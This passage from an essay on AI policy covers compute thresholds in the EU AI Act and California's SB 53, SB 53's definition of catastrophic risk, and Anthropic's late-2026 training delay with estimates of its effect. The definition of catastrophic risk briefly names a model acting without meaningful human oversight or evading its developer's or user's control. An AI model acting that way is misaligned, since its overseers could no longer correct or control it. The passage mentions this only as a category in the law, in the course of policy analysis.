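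### Compute triggers and SB 53

Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which models a rule covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Both rules assume that danger tends to rise with compute, but neither depends on it rising disproportionately.

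These cut-offs go out of date as software improves. At Forethought's estimated rate of improvement, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ about 20 months later. A fixed cut-off would then miss a model as capable as one it had covered before. It would also miss small specialised models and would not count the computing power an attacker uses to run a model.

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that compute is easy to check, and that developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. Gan cites research showing that regulators can detect compute and distinguish training from running models, though distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. The threshold also only has to select models for closer inspection. The European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model below it, and California's Department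 of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. These provisions address much of the criticism if officials act on them promptly.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form, so it is partly a rule about uplift.

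Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population is about 24 million times SB 53's threshold of fifty deaths. SB 53's threshold sets how much harm the law is concerned with, and doesn't identify a point at which danger jumps. Someone can support the law without accepting the scaling assumption or believing that AI could cause extinction. Because the threshold applies to a single incident, it leaves out harm that builds up through many smaller ones, which is how Bales thinks a catastrophe might happen.

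SB 53 also requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose those thresholds. Jackson and colleagues find that the California law, the EU Act and the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul all recommend assessing severe risks but leave the methods largely undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Companies therefore judge mostly for themselves how danger rises with capability.

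### Anthropic's training delay

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement to introduce safety controls and audits in areas such as biosecurity and computer security, but it does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. If only one of three companies slowed down, the reduction in risk would be only 27% of what it would be if the same rule bound all three.

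Anthropic took such a step on 30 November. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

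In its December reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. As a rough comparison, in Gan's scenario, stopping all development for six weeks at the start of the period while safety research continued would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 71%. A stop of two and a half days would lower it by about a quarter of a percentage point.

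Those figures exclude any benefit from better security, which does not depend on the length of the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This pause may do more than the training delay to keep dangerous abilities from the public, but it cannot stop other companies from releasing open-weight models.
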